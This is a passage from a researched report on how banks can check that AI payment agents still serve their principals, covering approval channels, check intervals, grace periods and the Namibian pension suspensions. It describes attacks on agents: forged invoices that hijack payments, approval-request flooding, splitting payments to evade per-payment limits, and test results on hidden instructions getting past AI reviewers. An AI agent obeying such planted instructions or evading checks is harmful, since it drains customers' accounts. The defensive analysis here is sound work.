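The bank can instead ask the joiner through a channel the agent cannot read or write to, such as the bank's app on a phone the agent cannot access. The bank should generate the message from the payment order it has received and include the payee, the account number and whether she has paid that account before. Her approval should apply only to that order, as it does in the Agent Authenticator design. Otherwise the agent could show her one payment and submit another.

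An attacker can still wear the joiner down by flooding her with approval requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated this attack, which always succeeded when the system did not limit the number of requests, and still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with limits in place, even when each approval applied only to the exact action displayed. The approver was simulated, so these rates may not hold for real customers. In a further simulation of fatigue, reducing the number of prompts improved security only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. For the joiner, a new payee or a changed account number probably matters more than another payment to a merchant she has used for years.

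### Comparing actions with the mandate

The bank can also check each payment against the mandate without asking anyone. It should run these checks on its own servers, because a model that has read a forged invoice may disregard a limit that exists only in its instructions. It should also limit the total spent over a period. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a large payment into small ones always succeeded when the policy limited only single payments, and never succeeded when it also limited the total. Because such rules are predictable, the joiner can find out in advance which payments the bank will refuse, though she will still reach the limit on total spending in the month when she re-equips her workshop.

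Such rules cannot determine whether she wants a permitted payment. Some agent makers therefore use a second AI model to compare each action with the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode does this in place of the old prompts, and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. The table shows how often dangerous or malicious actions got past a human or automated check in the 2026 tests that Anthropic published. The rows come from three tests that used different attacks, so only rows from the same test can be compared fairly. The last two rows come from the same test, but the model under attack also differs between them.

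| Check | Test | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Auto mode with three Claude models | Trajectory Labs' hidden instructions | 0% |
| Auto-review with GPT-5.6 Sol | Trajectory Labs' hidden instructions | 5.83% |

In the first test, the humans refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

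The 0% result is limited evidence of auto mode's effect, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every model, and the average success rate against the Claude models without auto mode was only 0.09%. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test of what a reviewer adds, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83% with it, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results. The attackers had also developed their methods against an older Claude model, and a thief who could practise on the current one might do better.

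Anthropic's data from real use favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may give their agents different work. Anthropic also relied on a model to grade the harm.

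The same post does not give the rate at which auto mode wrongly blocked harmless actions. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, but not how many of those refusals were mistakes. A bank considering such a reviewer would need to know the rate of mistaken refusals, because even if the reviewer wrongly stopped only 0.5% of legitimate payments, a customer who made 200 payments a year would have one blocked on average.

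The joiner's bank could not copy this method directly in any case, because auto mode can compare an action with what the user asked for, whereas the bank sees only a payment order. The agent's maker is better placed to run the reviewer, but the joiner may have no influence over how it works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that when the five commercial agents it reviewed offered an alternative to constant prompts, it was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over. The bank therefore still needs its own limits, but they should not be so tight that they generate constant requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggests that users who face hundreds of prompts switch them off.

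### Fraud within the mandate and under duress

Some hijackings, such as the forged reminder that leads the agent to pay a listed supplier twice, can pass all of these checks. The joiner might notice the second payment in a summary, but only if she remembers the first. An attacker who wants information instead of money may not trigger a payment check.

A principal under duress is harder still to detect. A violent partner might stand beside the joiner while she approves a new payee, or a caller who claims to be from the bank might persuade her that she is protecting her savings. In both cases she is alive, uses her own phone and fingerprint, and gives the correct answer through a channel that the agent cannot reach. The instructions come from her, so she also passes the test of control. According to Finologee, under the EU's new regulation a customer's successful authentication will not count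 as proof that she authorized the payment. That helps her recover the money but does not stop the payment.

A delay gives her a chance to get away from the person pressuring her or talk to somebody else. UK firms may hold certain payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying. Under the EU regulation, a customer's remote request to raise her spending limit will by default take effect only after four hours, and a request to shorten that delay will take just as long. The joiner's bank could apply the same delay when she widens her agent's mandate or adds a payee. This would also hold up honest customers with urgent bills, and it might not stop a partner who controls her phone every evening and can easily wait four hours.

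## Choosing how often and how strictly to check

A bank that checks an agent more often finds trouble sooner, but it also pays for more checks and turns away more honest users. A short calculation gives the interval that balances these effects, although its assumptions often fail.

### A formula for the interval

Suppose the bank checks each agent once every *T* units of time. Problems, such as an agent spending under a cancelled mandate, start at an average rate *r*, and each costs *L* per unit of time until a check catches it. Each check costs *c* to run. It also wrongly rejects an honest user with probability *f*, which does harm *E*, so the average cost of a check is *c* + *fE*. *E* has to include what the user suffers as well as what the bank pays to put things right.

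The bank runs 1/*T* checks per unit of time. Trouble is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 before the next one. If every check detects trouble, the total cost per unit of time is about

(*c* + *fE*)/*T* + *rLT*/2.

The first part falls as *T* grows and the second part rises. The derivative, −(*c* + *fE*)/*T*² + *rL*/2, is zero at

*T* = √(2(*c* + *fE*)/(*rL*)),

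which is the cheapest interval.

Engineers use the same formula for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as standby generators and stored missiles. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook on maintenance theory, derives it from the cost of a check, the failure rate and the loss per unit of time. According to the chapter, it has the same form as the classic formula for how often a business should reorder stock. For identity checks, the only change is that the cost of a check includes wrongful rejections. The formula is a good approximation when trouble is unlikely within any single interval.

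Total loss is lowest at the checking interval where checks and wrongful rejections together cause as much loss as undetected trouble. A scheme that loses far more to checks and wrongful rejections than to undetected trouble is therefore probably checking too often.

The total also changes slowly near its minimum, so making the interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in *r* causes a twofold error in the interval. A rough guess is therefore good enough to start with, which helps because banks have little experience of how often agents' mandates go wrong. When the probability of failure is unknown, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst possible cost.

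### Three worked examples

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Pensioner's proof of life | Automatic lookup of an agent's mandate | Joiner's confirmation that she still wants the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which trouble starts, *r* | 0.002 a year | 0.01 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Loss until caught, *L* | €6,000 a year | €1,000 an hour | €2 a day |
| Cost of running a check, *c* | €5 | Almost nothing | €0.40 |
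| Harm from wrongful rejection, *fE* | 1% × €500 = €5 | One in a million × €600 = €0.0006 | 2% × €50 = €1 |
| Best interval | 1.3 years | About 1 hour | About 100 days |

For the pension, trouble means a death that the register misses. If the scheme ignored the harm to living pensioners, the best interval would seem to be 0.9 years. Using that interval would raise the true total cost by only 6%, but pensioners would bear more of it. About 11,000 in a million would wrongly fail a check each year, instead of about 7,700. Checking every six months, as Pakistan used to require, would cost 48% more than checking at the true best interval on these inputs.

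In the second example, *r* has to be converted to an hourly rate, 0.01/8,760, to match *L*. Checking every ten seconds instead of every hour would raise the annual cost per agent from about €10 to about €1,900, nearly all of it from the three or so false alarms a year calculated earlier. The computing is very cheap. A complete heartbeat authentication took 0.26 milliseconds in Deochake's tests. If processor time, at five cents per hour, were the only cost, the formula would give an interval of about nine seconds. A false-alarm rate of one in a million therefore moves the best interval from seconds to an hour, assuming a false alarm locks the agent out until a person repairs it. If the agent can try again a moment later, *E* is tiny and very frequent checks become reasonable.

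The third result is close to open banking's old 90-day interval only because of the inputs. If the wrongful rejection rate were 16%, the minimum at the open banking provider described earlier, the best interval would be about 250 days. If the joiner's mandate lasted only two months, she would not need a separate confirmation, because she would have to renew the mandate before the confirmation was due.

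### How strict to make the test

Suppose 0.1% of a million agents are impostors, and a test detects 99% of impostors but wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate agents. It would reject 990 of the 1,000 impostors and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate agents. Only 9% of the rejected agents would be impostors, because impostors are so rare. Testing a group that already looks suspicious helps, though perhaps not enough. HMRC selected families by their flight records and still had to accept as legitimate 59% of those whose payments it had stopped.

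If the bank removed the 990 impostors and reinstated the legitimate agents, only ten impostors would be left for the next round. Unless new ones arrived, the same test would then reject about ten impostors and another 9,990 legitimate agents. A high success rate in the first month is therefore a poor reason to repeat the test every month, and the rate at which new impostors appear matters more.

The bank could give the rejected agents a second test before suspending any of them. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 980 impostors and 100 legitimate agents would fail both. The bank would miss ten more impostors but spare 9,890 legitimate agents.

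The bank can weigh the effects of stricter checks in the same way as those of more frequent ones. In the example of the 10,000 agents and the suspicion score, the stricter limit stopped four more hijacked agents but suspended about 300 more honest firms, so it is worth using only if a hijacked agent does more than about 75 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. The bank could also run the lenient test twice. That test caught 60% of hijacked agents and suspended 1% of honest ones, so two independent rounds would catch 84% and suspend about 2%. This is better on both counts than the strict test, which caught 80% and suspended 4%, provided that the second round brings new evidence.

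For heartbeats, strictness depends on how old a message may be. In Deochake's simulation with 10% of messages lost, raising the maximum age from 10 to 30 seconds reduced wrongful rejections from 1.11% to 0.15%, but a stopped agent could continue for up to 20 seconds longer.

Small error rates also add up over time. If each check wrongly rejects a legitimate user with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in *n* checks is

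1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a monthly check wrongly rejects 1% of users each time, a user has an 11.4% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of being wrongly rejected at least once in a year. To keep that yearly chance at 1%, a monthly check could wrongly reject only about one user in 1,200, and a daily check about one in 36,000.

### When the same people keep failing

The 11.4% figure assumes that each month's failures are independent. At the opposite extreme, the same 1% of users fail every check, perhaps because their fingerprints have worn away, and nobody else ever fails. Monthly checks then wrongly reject 1% of users in a year instead of 11.4%, but they reject each of them twelve times. A million users would produce 120,000 wrongful rejections a year in both cases, so a bank can only tell the cases apart if it also knows how many different people failed and how often each of them did.

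Jharkhand's households without a linked Aadhaar number were closer to the second extreme. The harm *E* is not constant here, because a household that misses its rations every month for a year suffers much more than twelve households that each miss one month. Checking less often would reduce the number of failures, but these households would still fail every check.

The formula assumes that each check detects all trouble, but some impostors pass every time. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that make mistakes. In the simple model, if each check independently detects trouble with probability *d*, trouble lasts *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) on average, where *T* is the time between checks. When *d* is 50%, trouble lasts three times as long as with a perfect test, and the joiner's best interval falls from about 100 days to 58.

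But if the test always misses the same 50% of impostors, such as those enrolled under a false name, repeating it won't catch them. Checking can then catch only the other half, so the best interval rises to about 143 days. Before running a weak test more often, the bank needs to know whether an impostor who passed it once would pass it again. It could find out by planting impostors and testing each of them repeatedly.

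### Attackers who know the timetable

A dishonest person, unlike a generator, may know when an inspection is coming. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a taxpayer who starts paying just before an inspection. If past evasion leaves no trace, an inspector who follows a fixed timetable catches almost nothing, so inspections have to come at random times. Economists use the term "window dressing" for a similar trick, in which a firm improves its standards shortly before a known inspection date and relaxes them afterwards.

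If checks come at a constant random rate with an average gap of *T*, trouble lasts *T* on average, compared with *T*/2 on a fixed timetable, because it is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one. The best average gap is then √((*c* + *fE*)/(*rL*)), about 30% shorter than the best fixed gap, and the total cost is 41% higher. Random timing is therefore worthwhile only if someone would otherwise exploit the timetable.

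A partly random schedule delays detection much less than a fully random one. If the joiner's bank chose each gap at random between 50 and 150 days, trouble would last 54 days on average, compared with 50 on a fixed 100-day timetable. But a thief would still have 50 safe days after each check. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, find that a similar mixture is best when an inspector wants both to learn about firms and to keep them honest. The inspector leaves each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then visits some firms immediately and the rest at random times. Fixed dates are best if the inspector mainly wants information, and purely random visits are best if the main concern is firms' incentives.

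An agent needs a different check for each purpose. A joiner who has lost interest in her agent is not hiding anything, so the bank can ask her on a known date, which also makes false requests easier for her to recognise. Reviews meant to catch a hijacker should be unpredictable and look like ordinary business, because an attacker who can recognise a test only has to behave well while it lasts. The bank could review randomly chosen payments after the agent has submitted them.

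*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, studies a related problem. An attacker steals a password and can tell when it has changed, and the owner can regain control by changing it. If the owner resets the password every 90 days, the attacker can steal each new one straight after the reset and control the account almost all the time. The paper therefore recommends resetting at random intervals.

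They also show that replacing keys often can make an attack unprofitable. In their illustrative example, an attack costs $10,000 and yields 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to the thief. The thief needs three months to recover the cost, so a company that replaces its keys slightly more often than that removes the profit. At $1 a replacement, this costs the company about $4 per key per year. Frequent replacement wouldn't deter a thief whose motive isn't money, and just testing the keys wouldn't have the same effect.

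### Questions asked too often

In the formula, a check works equally well however often it is repeated. That is roughly true of digital signatures, but people pay less attention when they are asked more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joiner with an unwanted agent has a 60% chance of noticing and saying no when the bank asks every 90 days, but only a 20% chance when it asks every 30 days. Asking monthly instead of quarterly would then increase the average time the unwanted agent lasts from 105 days to 135.

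No one knows how quickly attention falls at such long intervals. The decline in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands happened within a single coding session. A bank could measure the effect by randomly assigning customers to different intervals and including in the question a merchant they have never used.

This problem has a longer history with passwords. According to NIST, people who know they will soon have to change a password tend to choose a weaker one, then alter it in a predictable way, for instance by raising a number at the end. The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, forbids services to require regular password changes, but still requires them to force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

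NIST still limits how long users can stay logged in, but it has relaxed those limits. An earlier edition of its standard, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required users at the middle of three security levels to log in again after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes of inactivity. NIST now recommends 24 hours, or one hour of inactivity. NIST's *Session Management* explains that constant demands for credentials lead people to find workarounds, which defeat the purpose of the checks.

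An inactivity limit works for a person because activity suggests that the person is still there. An agent can stay active for months without its principal, so the limit should not be copied directly to agents. For this reason, *Session Management* forbids a relying party to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present. The joiner's bank should restart the 100-day clock when she confirms the mandate, not when her agent makes a payment.

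### Checks triggered by events and amounts

The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily. If a thief can empty the account with one payment, a check an hour later can only detect the theft. No practical interval would prevent it, so the check has to come before the payment.

Let *p* be the probability that a particular payment is fraudulent and *V* the amount the bank or customer would lose. If the check catches every fraudulent payment, it is worth making when

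*pV* > *c* + *fE*.

Suppose a confirmation from the joiner costs €1.40, as in the table, and one in 1,000 payments to new payees is fraudulent. The bank should then ask her about payments to new payees above €1,400. If the fraud rate is one in 100,000 for a familiar supplier with an unchanged account number, the threshold is €140,000, so the bank would never ask about payments within her €2,000 limit. Whether the payee is new therefore matters far more than whether the invoice is for €300 or €1,900. As with other limits, the bank should apply the threshold to the total sent to each new payee.

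If she catches only half of the fraudulent payments, both thresholds double. The threshold for new payees rises to €2,800, which is above her limit, so on these numbers the question is no longer worth asking. The bank would need a clearer question or a different check.

Blackburn and colleagues propose a system of this kind, in which a relying party tests whether its evidence is recent enough each time it depends on it. Each piece of evidence has its own maximum age, so downloading a new revocation list does not make an old identity check acceptable. The maximum age also depends on the risk:

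- For a small, reversible payment to a known payee, a stored copy of the agent's status is enough.
- For a normal payment to a vendor, the copy must be more recent, and the system looks up the live status if the evidence has changed.
- For a new payee, a changed destination, or a large or irreversible payment, the system always looks up the live status and may require a person's approval.

Events other than payments can also justify a check. If the joiner changes her phone number, the probability that someone else controls her account may jump. Suppose her next scheduled confirmation is 50 days away and an account takeover costs €2 a day. Waiting would cost €100 if someone else had control, so an immediate check at €1.40 is worthwhile if the probability of a takeover is above 1.4%. When the risk stays high, the bank can shorten the interval between checks instead. *Inspection Policies* describes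 a method that sets the frequency of checks in proportion to the square root of the failure rate, so an agent at 100 times the usual risk should be checked ten times as often.

A result from control engineering suggests how much event-triggered checks might help. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) compares correcting a randomly drifting quantity at fixed times with correcting it only when the drift reaches a limit. With the same average number of corrections, fixed timing leaves three times the average squared error in the simplest case. With *n* drifting quantities, it leaves at least 1 + 2/*n* times as much, so with ten the difference may be only 20%. But the event-based method needs a sensor that monitors the drift continuously. A bank can continuously monitor account numbers and payment totals, but not whether the joiner still wants her agent.

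Events therefore work best as triggers for a check when the bank can see them, they are closely linked to trouble, and the loss would follow quickly. Scheduled checks are still needed for changes that leave no sign, such as an unregistered death or a gradual loss of interest, but good triggers allow them to be less frequent. If triggers caught 70% of the trouble in the joiner's example immediately, the scheduled question would only be needed for the other 30%, and its best interval would rise from about 100 days to about 185.

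## Deciding what happens when a check fails

After 100 days the joiner's bank asks whether she still wants her agent, and she does not reply. Her silence is as hard to interpret as that of the families who never answered HMRC, but the bank has to decide what the agent can do in the meantime. In 2026 Namibia's government faced the same decision about 15,825 pensioners and stopped paying all of them.

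### Namibia's missing pensioners

In October 2025 Namibia's finance ministry began asking nearly 30,000 of the country's 209,226 old-age pensioners to verify their details. Only about half came forward, according to allAfrica's *Over 15,000 Pensioners' Grants Suspended* (2026). By early June the government had suspended the grants of the rest, about one pensioner in 13, because it could not confirm their details in the national population register.

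A spokesperson for the gender ministry, which had taken over the exercise, said in The Namibian's *System Says No to Hungry Pensioners* (2026) that "either they did not get the message or are not alive." These two explanations call for opposite responses. The ministry had reason to worry about deaths, since relatives had collected dead pensioners' grants before. The Namibian's *Audit Finds N$28.8m in Duplicate Child Grant Payments* (2026) later reported that the ministry had paid over N$43 million to dead people in 2024/25, though that total may include grants other than pensions.

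Many living pensioners had not heard about the check, which the government had publicized through radio and community meetings. Wilhelmina Marais, 65, whose household lived on her pension, told The Namibian that the post office that passed on such news in her area was usually closed. An activist, Junia Kaindjee, demanded 30 days' written notice before any future suspension. The ministry replied that pensioners must verify twice a year and have a month's grace period, but that doesn't help people who don't know it has started.

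Remoteness cannot be the main explanation, because 10,156 of the suspended pensioners were in Khomas, the region around the capital. Faulty records caused some of the trouble. Seibeb, a reporter for Namibia's NBC News, lists pensioners registered under old South West African identity documents, under application slips, or with conflicting dates of birth. Officials also found people using dead people's documents. A family in the town of Rehoboth said officials had removed a woman reported to be 120 from the rolls because they suspected she had died, and then asked her daughter to bring her in for fingerprinting (The Namibian's *Hardap pensioners await grant lifeline*).

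The ministry promised back pay for the whole suspension. In July it set a deadline of the 31st, after which there would be "no further administrative processing", according to allAfrica's *Suspended Government Grant Beneficiaries Have Until End of July to Be Verified* (2026). Some people who had already complied were still waiting. Negumbo Shikoyeni, 81, told Seibeb that he had handed in his papers a month earlier, had received nothing since May, and could no longer afford his blood pressure medicine.

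More than 8,000 people were back on the system in June, but only about 2,000 more had been reinstated by September. The minister then told parliament that the exercise had affected 15,785 people, that payments had resumed for 10,066 of them, and that 5,719 cases were unresolved (*5 719 still await social aid*). She hoped to clear the backlog by October with overtime and, according to The Namibian's *15 000 pensioners set for October payout*, temporary staff. She gave no firm deadline and did not say how many months of arrears the ministry would pay.

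At least 64% of the suspensions were therefore wrongful rejections. The other 36% include people whose papers officials had yet to process, so that figure is not a count of the dead. One missed monthly payment of N$1,600 for each of the 10,066 people came to about N$16 million, more than a third of what the auditor found going to dead people in a year.

An organisation can also cause a check to fail by not processing the replies it receives. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began new annual checks in March 2026 and suspended payments to people who had already replied, because its staff had not processed their answers. According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), it had expected a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Some email alerts also failed to go out. The backlog led to suspensions for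 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 on supplementary help, in a programme that had carried out about 137,000 reviews. The joiner's bank should treat the deadline as met when her reply arrives, even if nobody has read it yet.

### Delaying the money, or paying it over a counter

South Africa's social security agency delays payment of a grant under review before it considers stopping the grant. In August 2026 it paid most old-age pensioners on Tuesday the 4th and those under review on Friday the 7th, then asked the second group to visit an office that month (SASSA's *Grants under review to be paid on the fourth payment day* (2026)). Someone who never saw the agency's text message will notice the missing money but wait only three days for it. If they still do nothing, the agency may suspend the grant.

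In *Media briefing on plans to strengthen social development sector*, the social development minister, Pule, said that the agency flagged over 420,000 grants for review in 2025/26 and that about 160,000 people still failed to complete one. She also acknowledged panic and long queues. The figures don't separate people who had lost their entitlement from people who had missed the message, or isolate the effect of the later payment date.

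Italy has a neater method for its pensioners abroad. *Pagamento delle prestazioni all’estero. Accertamento dell’esistenza in vita. Prima fase anno 2026* (2025), a circular from the national pension institute, INPS, sets out the rules for 2026. Citibank, which makes the payments, starts posting life certificates on 20 March to pensioners in the Americas, Asia, Scandinavia and eastern Europe, who have until 18 July to return them. If a certificate does not arrive, Citibank sends the August pension to a Western Union counter as cash. Staff there check photo identification, so collecting the money in person proves that the pensioner is alive and replaces the form. If the pensioner collects by 19 August, normal payments resume in September. Otherwise the pension stops, but the cash stays available for 90 days, and collecting it late restarts payments from the next possible month.

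A living pensioner who ignored the letter can collect the money and prove they are alive in one trip, while a family hiding a death has to send an impostor with convincing papers. Collection by a legal representative does not count as proof. The method is unavailable where Western Union has no agencies, for pensions above €6,300 or $6,800 a month, and for people registered as living in Italy. In these cases, payment stops in August. The rest of the world follows the same procedure in winter, with cash in February (INPS's *Launch of the second step of the proof of life procedure* (2025)), and Citi still runs a telephone line for pensioners in this "cash conversion". INPS sets out the rules but does not say how many pensioners use the counter or how many deaths it reveals, so the case for the method rests on its design.

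The joiner's bank could copy this by having the agent prepare the next payment after a missed confirmation and the joiner release it with her passkey. Paying the timber merchant this way would also show that she was alive and had her phone. It would be weaker evidence that she wanted to keep the agent for another 100 days, so the bank should ask her that on the same screen.

### Refusing by default or allowing a grace period

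One reason to refuse by default is that an attacker may have caused the silence. If silence leaves the agent's powers intact, a thief who can divert the joiner's messages never has to forge an answer. A check without consequences also gives nobody a reason to respond, as in the years when Brazil blocked no pensions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) applies refusal by default to the most consequential actions of agents that change computer infrastructure. The agent can only propose a change, and a separate program, the broker, carries it out. Just before acting, the broker checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval and that conditions have not changed since it was given.

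The argument for a grace period is that most silent people have done nothing wrong. With the invented figures used earlier for the joiner's confirmation, about 1.4% of mandates become unwanted between checks 100 days apart. If the principals of all those mandates stayed silent, along with 16% of the others (the minimum wrongful rejection rate at the open banking provider), only about 8% of silent principals would have an unwanted mandate.

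Suppose 1,000 principals fail to answer a check, and 80 of them have unwanted agents that cost them €2 a day each. Suspending every agent immediately would cost the other 920 principals €50 each, or €46,000 in total. If the bank waits a week and half of the 920 reply, it avoids €23,000 of that harm, while the unwanted agents cost €1,120. But if thieves had caused 11 of the silences and each took a single €2,000 payment during the week, the losses from waiting would exceed the savings. The bank should therefore wait, but limit what the agents can do in the meantime.

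If agents stop working whenever a check fails, anyone able to block the bank's messages could also keep a firm from paying its suppliers, and a fault at the bank could stop every customer's agent at once.

The right default depends on what the agent does:

- **Payments.** The bank should refuse new payees, changed account numbers and higher limits as soon as a confirmation is overdue by more than a few days. Ordinary bills to familiar suppliers can have a longer grace period.
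- **Medical and safety functions.** Stopping can itself cause the injury. An agent that watches a patient's glucose readings should go on watching and raising alarms until a nurse has taken over, however late the paperwork is. It should not change an insulin dose on an overdue mandate.
- **Read-only work.** Reading leaves nothing to repair, so this can have the longest grace period. A leak is permanent, though, so the agent should keep to the records it normally reads, with no bulk downloads, and lose access to sensitive files early.

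### A sequence for a missing answer

The time limits below are suggestions for a small firm's payment agent, counted from the moment the bank first asks.

| Step | Trigger | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry: check the delivery record and ask again | No answer after 24 hours | 24 hours | The bank's software |
| Warn the joiner by a second route | No answer after 48 hours | 24 hours | The bank's software |
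| Allow only low-risk or reversible actions | No answer after 72 hours | 4 days | The software, within limits she chose when she set up the mandate |
| Pause all payments | No answer after 7 days | 23 days | The software, but a named member of staff can postpone it |
| Revoke the credential | No answer after 30 days | Permanent | A named member of staff, after searching the death register and trying to call her |

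The second route must bypass the agent and use contact details that the bank already held. A text message and an app notification both depend on the same phone, so a call to the workshop or a letter is better.

To choose which actions to allow in the third step, the bank could adapt the score that He and Yu use to decide how much scrutiny a proposed action needs:

*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*.

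*B* is how much the action affects, *P* the extra access it needs, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* how hard it is to undo and *U* how uncertain the evidence is. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. Because the terms are added, a €2,000 transfer to a thief might score low, since it affects one account and exposes no data, even though nobody can get the money back. He and Yu allow for this by letting policy impose stricter requirements on a whole class of actions whatever the score, and a bank should do this for payments to new payees. The agent can continue to draft payments without sending them, because a draft is fully reversible.

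Software can pause an agent's credential on its own because a pause is easy to undo. Reversing a revocation means enrolling the agent again, so a person should review the case before the credential is revoked. A pause still needs an end date, because a credential that stays paused for years is open to the same fraud as Hyderabad's dormant pension accounts.

The sequence takes seconds for automatic checks. A heartbeat scheme already tolerates a few lost messages before it stops an agent, and the next valid heartbeat can restore access without anyone revoking anything.

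### When the answer is wrong

A wrong answer usually needs a faster response than a missing one, but the bank has to know who gave it. If the joiner uses her passkey to say she no longer wants the agent, the bank should revoke its credential immediately. A thief with her phone could do the same, but that would only be a nuisance. If she says she doesn't recognise a payment, the bank should pause the agent within seconds and have someone call her, since she may be mistaken. If an answer signed with the agent's genuine key contains an old counter value, someone may have cloned the agent. The bank can send one new challenge and pause the agent if the answer is wrong again.

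An invalid signature is different because anyone can send one. The bank should refuse that request but let the agent keep running. Otherwise a stranger could shut down the joiner's agent by sending the bank requests with invalid signatures in its name.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Suppose the agent pays an invoice and the bank pauses it before it marks the invoice as paid in the joiner's accounts. When the agent starts again, it sees an unpaid invoice and pays it a second time. A safe stop needs preparation before the task begins, and He and Yu require each proposed action to state in advance what must be true before it, what should be true afterwards, and how to reverse it. The stop can then follow a fixed order:

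1. The bank refuses new tasks from the agent.
2. It lets any indivisible step finish. A transfer either goes through completely or does not start.
3. For each unfinished task, a program completes the remaining steps, reverses the earlier ones, or passes the task to a person, according to the plan made in advance.
4. The bank records what the agent has finished and what is pending, somewhere the agent cannot alter.
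5. It withdraws the agent's remaining permissions.

After a missed confirmation, the agent can do the cleanup in the third step. If the bank suspects a hijacking, a separate program has to do it, because a hijacked agent could use the extra time to steal. To prevent double payment, the bank can derive each payment's reference number from the supplier and invoice number and refuse to pay the same reference twice. The experiment with agents restored from backups showed that a reference number invented by the agent is not enough.

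Finishing an interrupted change is sometimes safer than reversing it. He and Yu give the example of an agent that replaces database passwords. If it stops after changing a password but before giving the new one to the programs that need it, those programs fail. Restoring the old password would fix that, but if the agent was replacing it because someone had stolen it, the cleanup program should finish the change instead.

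### Reinstatement and losses

When the joiner confirms during a restriction or a pause, the bank should restore the agent at once, without waiting for an office to approve it. In Namibia's Hardap region, local staff had cleared over 400 pensioners who then had to wait for a signature from head office. The agent should get a new token. The bank should show the joiner the payments it held instead of releasing them all together, because she may have paid some of them herself in the meantime. The broker's test for changed conditions serves the same purpose in He and Yu's design.

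A bank also needs enough staff to reverse its suspensions. If it sends requests to 10,000 customers on the same day and 16% don't reply, it has 1,600 cases to deal with at once. Spreading the requests over 100 days reduces that to 16 a day.

Back pay replaces the money, but it comes too late for what someone needed in the meantime, such as Shikoyeni's medicine. It can also take effort to get. INPS restarts the monthly pension automatically once a pensioner collects a payment at the counter, but the pensioner has to apply to a local office for any instalments missed during the suspension, and the office may ask for another proof of life. The joiner is owed no back pay, since her money never left her account, but she loses money to late fees and missed discounts, and a supplier stops delivering.

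The bank should pay for these losses without waiting for a claim if it never sent its notice, received her reply but did not process it, or paused the wrong agent. If it paid only for fraud, it would have a financial reason to suspend too many people. If she received several warnings and ignored them, she could reasonably bear the loss.

### The joiner's missed confirmation, hour by hour

The joiner goes walking in the mountains for a week with her phone off. Her mandate covers six regular suppliers and allows new ones.

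| Hour | What happens | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 9:00) | The bank's app asks her to confirm the mandate | Everything in the mandate |
| 24 | The bank sees that the message has not reached her phone and sends it again | Everything in the mandate |
| 48 | The bank calls the workshop's landline and leaves a message asking her to open the app | Everything in the mandate |
| 72 (Thursday, 9:00) | The restriction begins | Pay the six suppliers their usual amounts; draft other payments |
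| 77 | The agent pays the timber merchant €640. It also submits €1,150 for a new hardware supplier, which the bank holds | The same |
| 168 (Monday, 9:00) | The pause begins. A transfer already under way finishes, and the bank saves the list of unpaid invoices | Read invoices and draft payments |
| 172 | She switches on her phone, reads a summary of the agent's payments and confirms with her passkey | Everything in the mandate, under a new token |
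| 173 | She approves the hardware payment, which is four days late | Everything in the mandate |

If she had pressed "no" at hour 172, the bank would have revoked the credential immediately and left her to pay the hardware invoice herself. The bank relies on its other defences for the first 72 hours, such as asking her about large payments to new payees, so a thief who hijacked the agent on the first Monday would have faced no new obstacle until then. If she had died just after her previous confirmation and nobody had told the bank, the agent could have kept paying her regular suppliers for 107 days.

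## Providing other routes for legitimate users who cannot pass

The joiner could end her agent's suspension in minutes because she had a phone and a passkey. An honest customer without them might fail every check and need an override, so the bank has to work out in advance which honest customers would fail and why.

### Who may fail an agent check

The evidence in this table comes from benefits, websites and phones. It shows that these problems occur, but not how often a recurring check on agents would cause them.

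| Group | Why they may fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People without accepted identity documents | They cannot enrol | Cases in benefit schemes |
| People without a smartphone or a stable phone number | They cannot receive the question or the code | Cases in benefit schemes |
| People who need a helper | The helper's face or passkey does not match | Cases in benefit schemes |
| Disabled people who use an agent as an aid | The check demands something the agent was doing for them | Prediction; visual puzzles on websites already exclude blind people |
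| Small developers | Their agents are not on a site's approved list | Partly measured: sites refused an unknown research bot more often than a browser |
| People who run open models on their own machines | No company signs for the agent, and its software matches no approved version | Prediction; independent phone systems are the nearest precedent |

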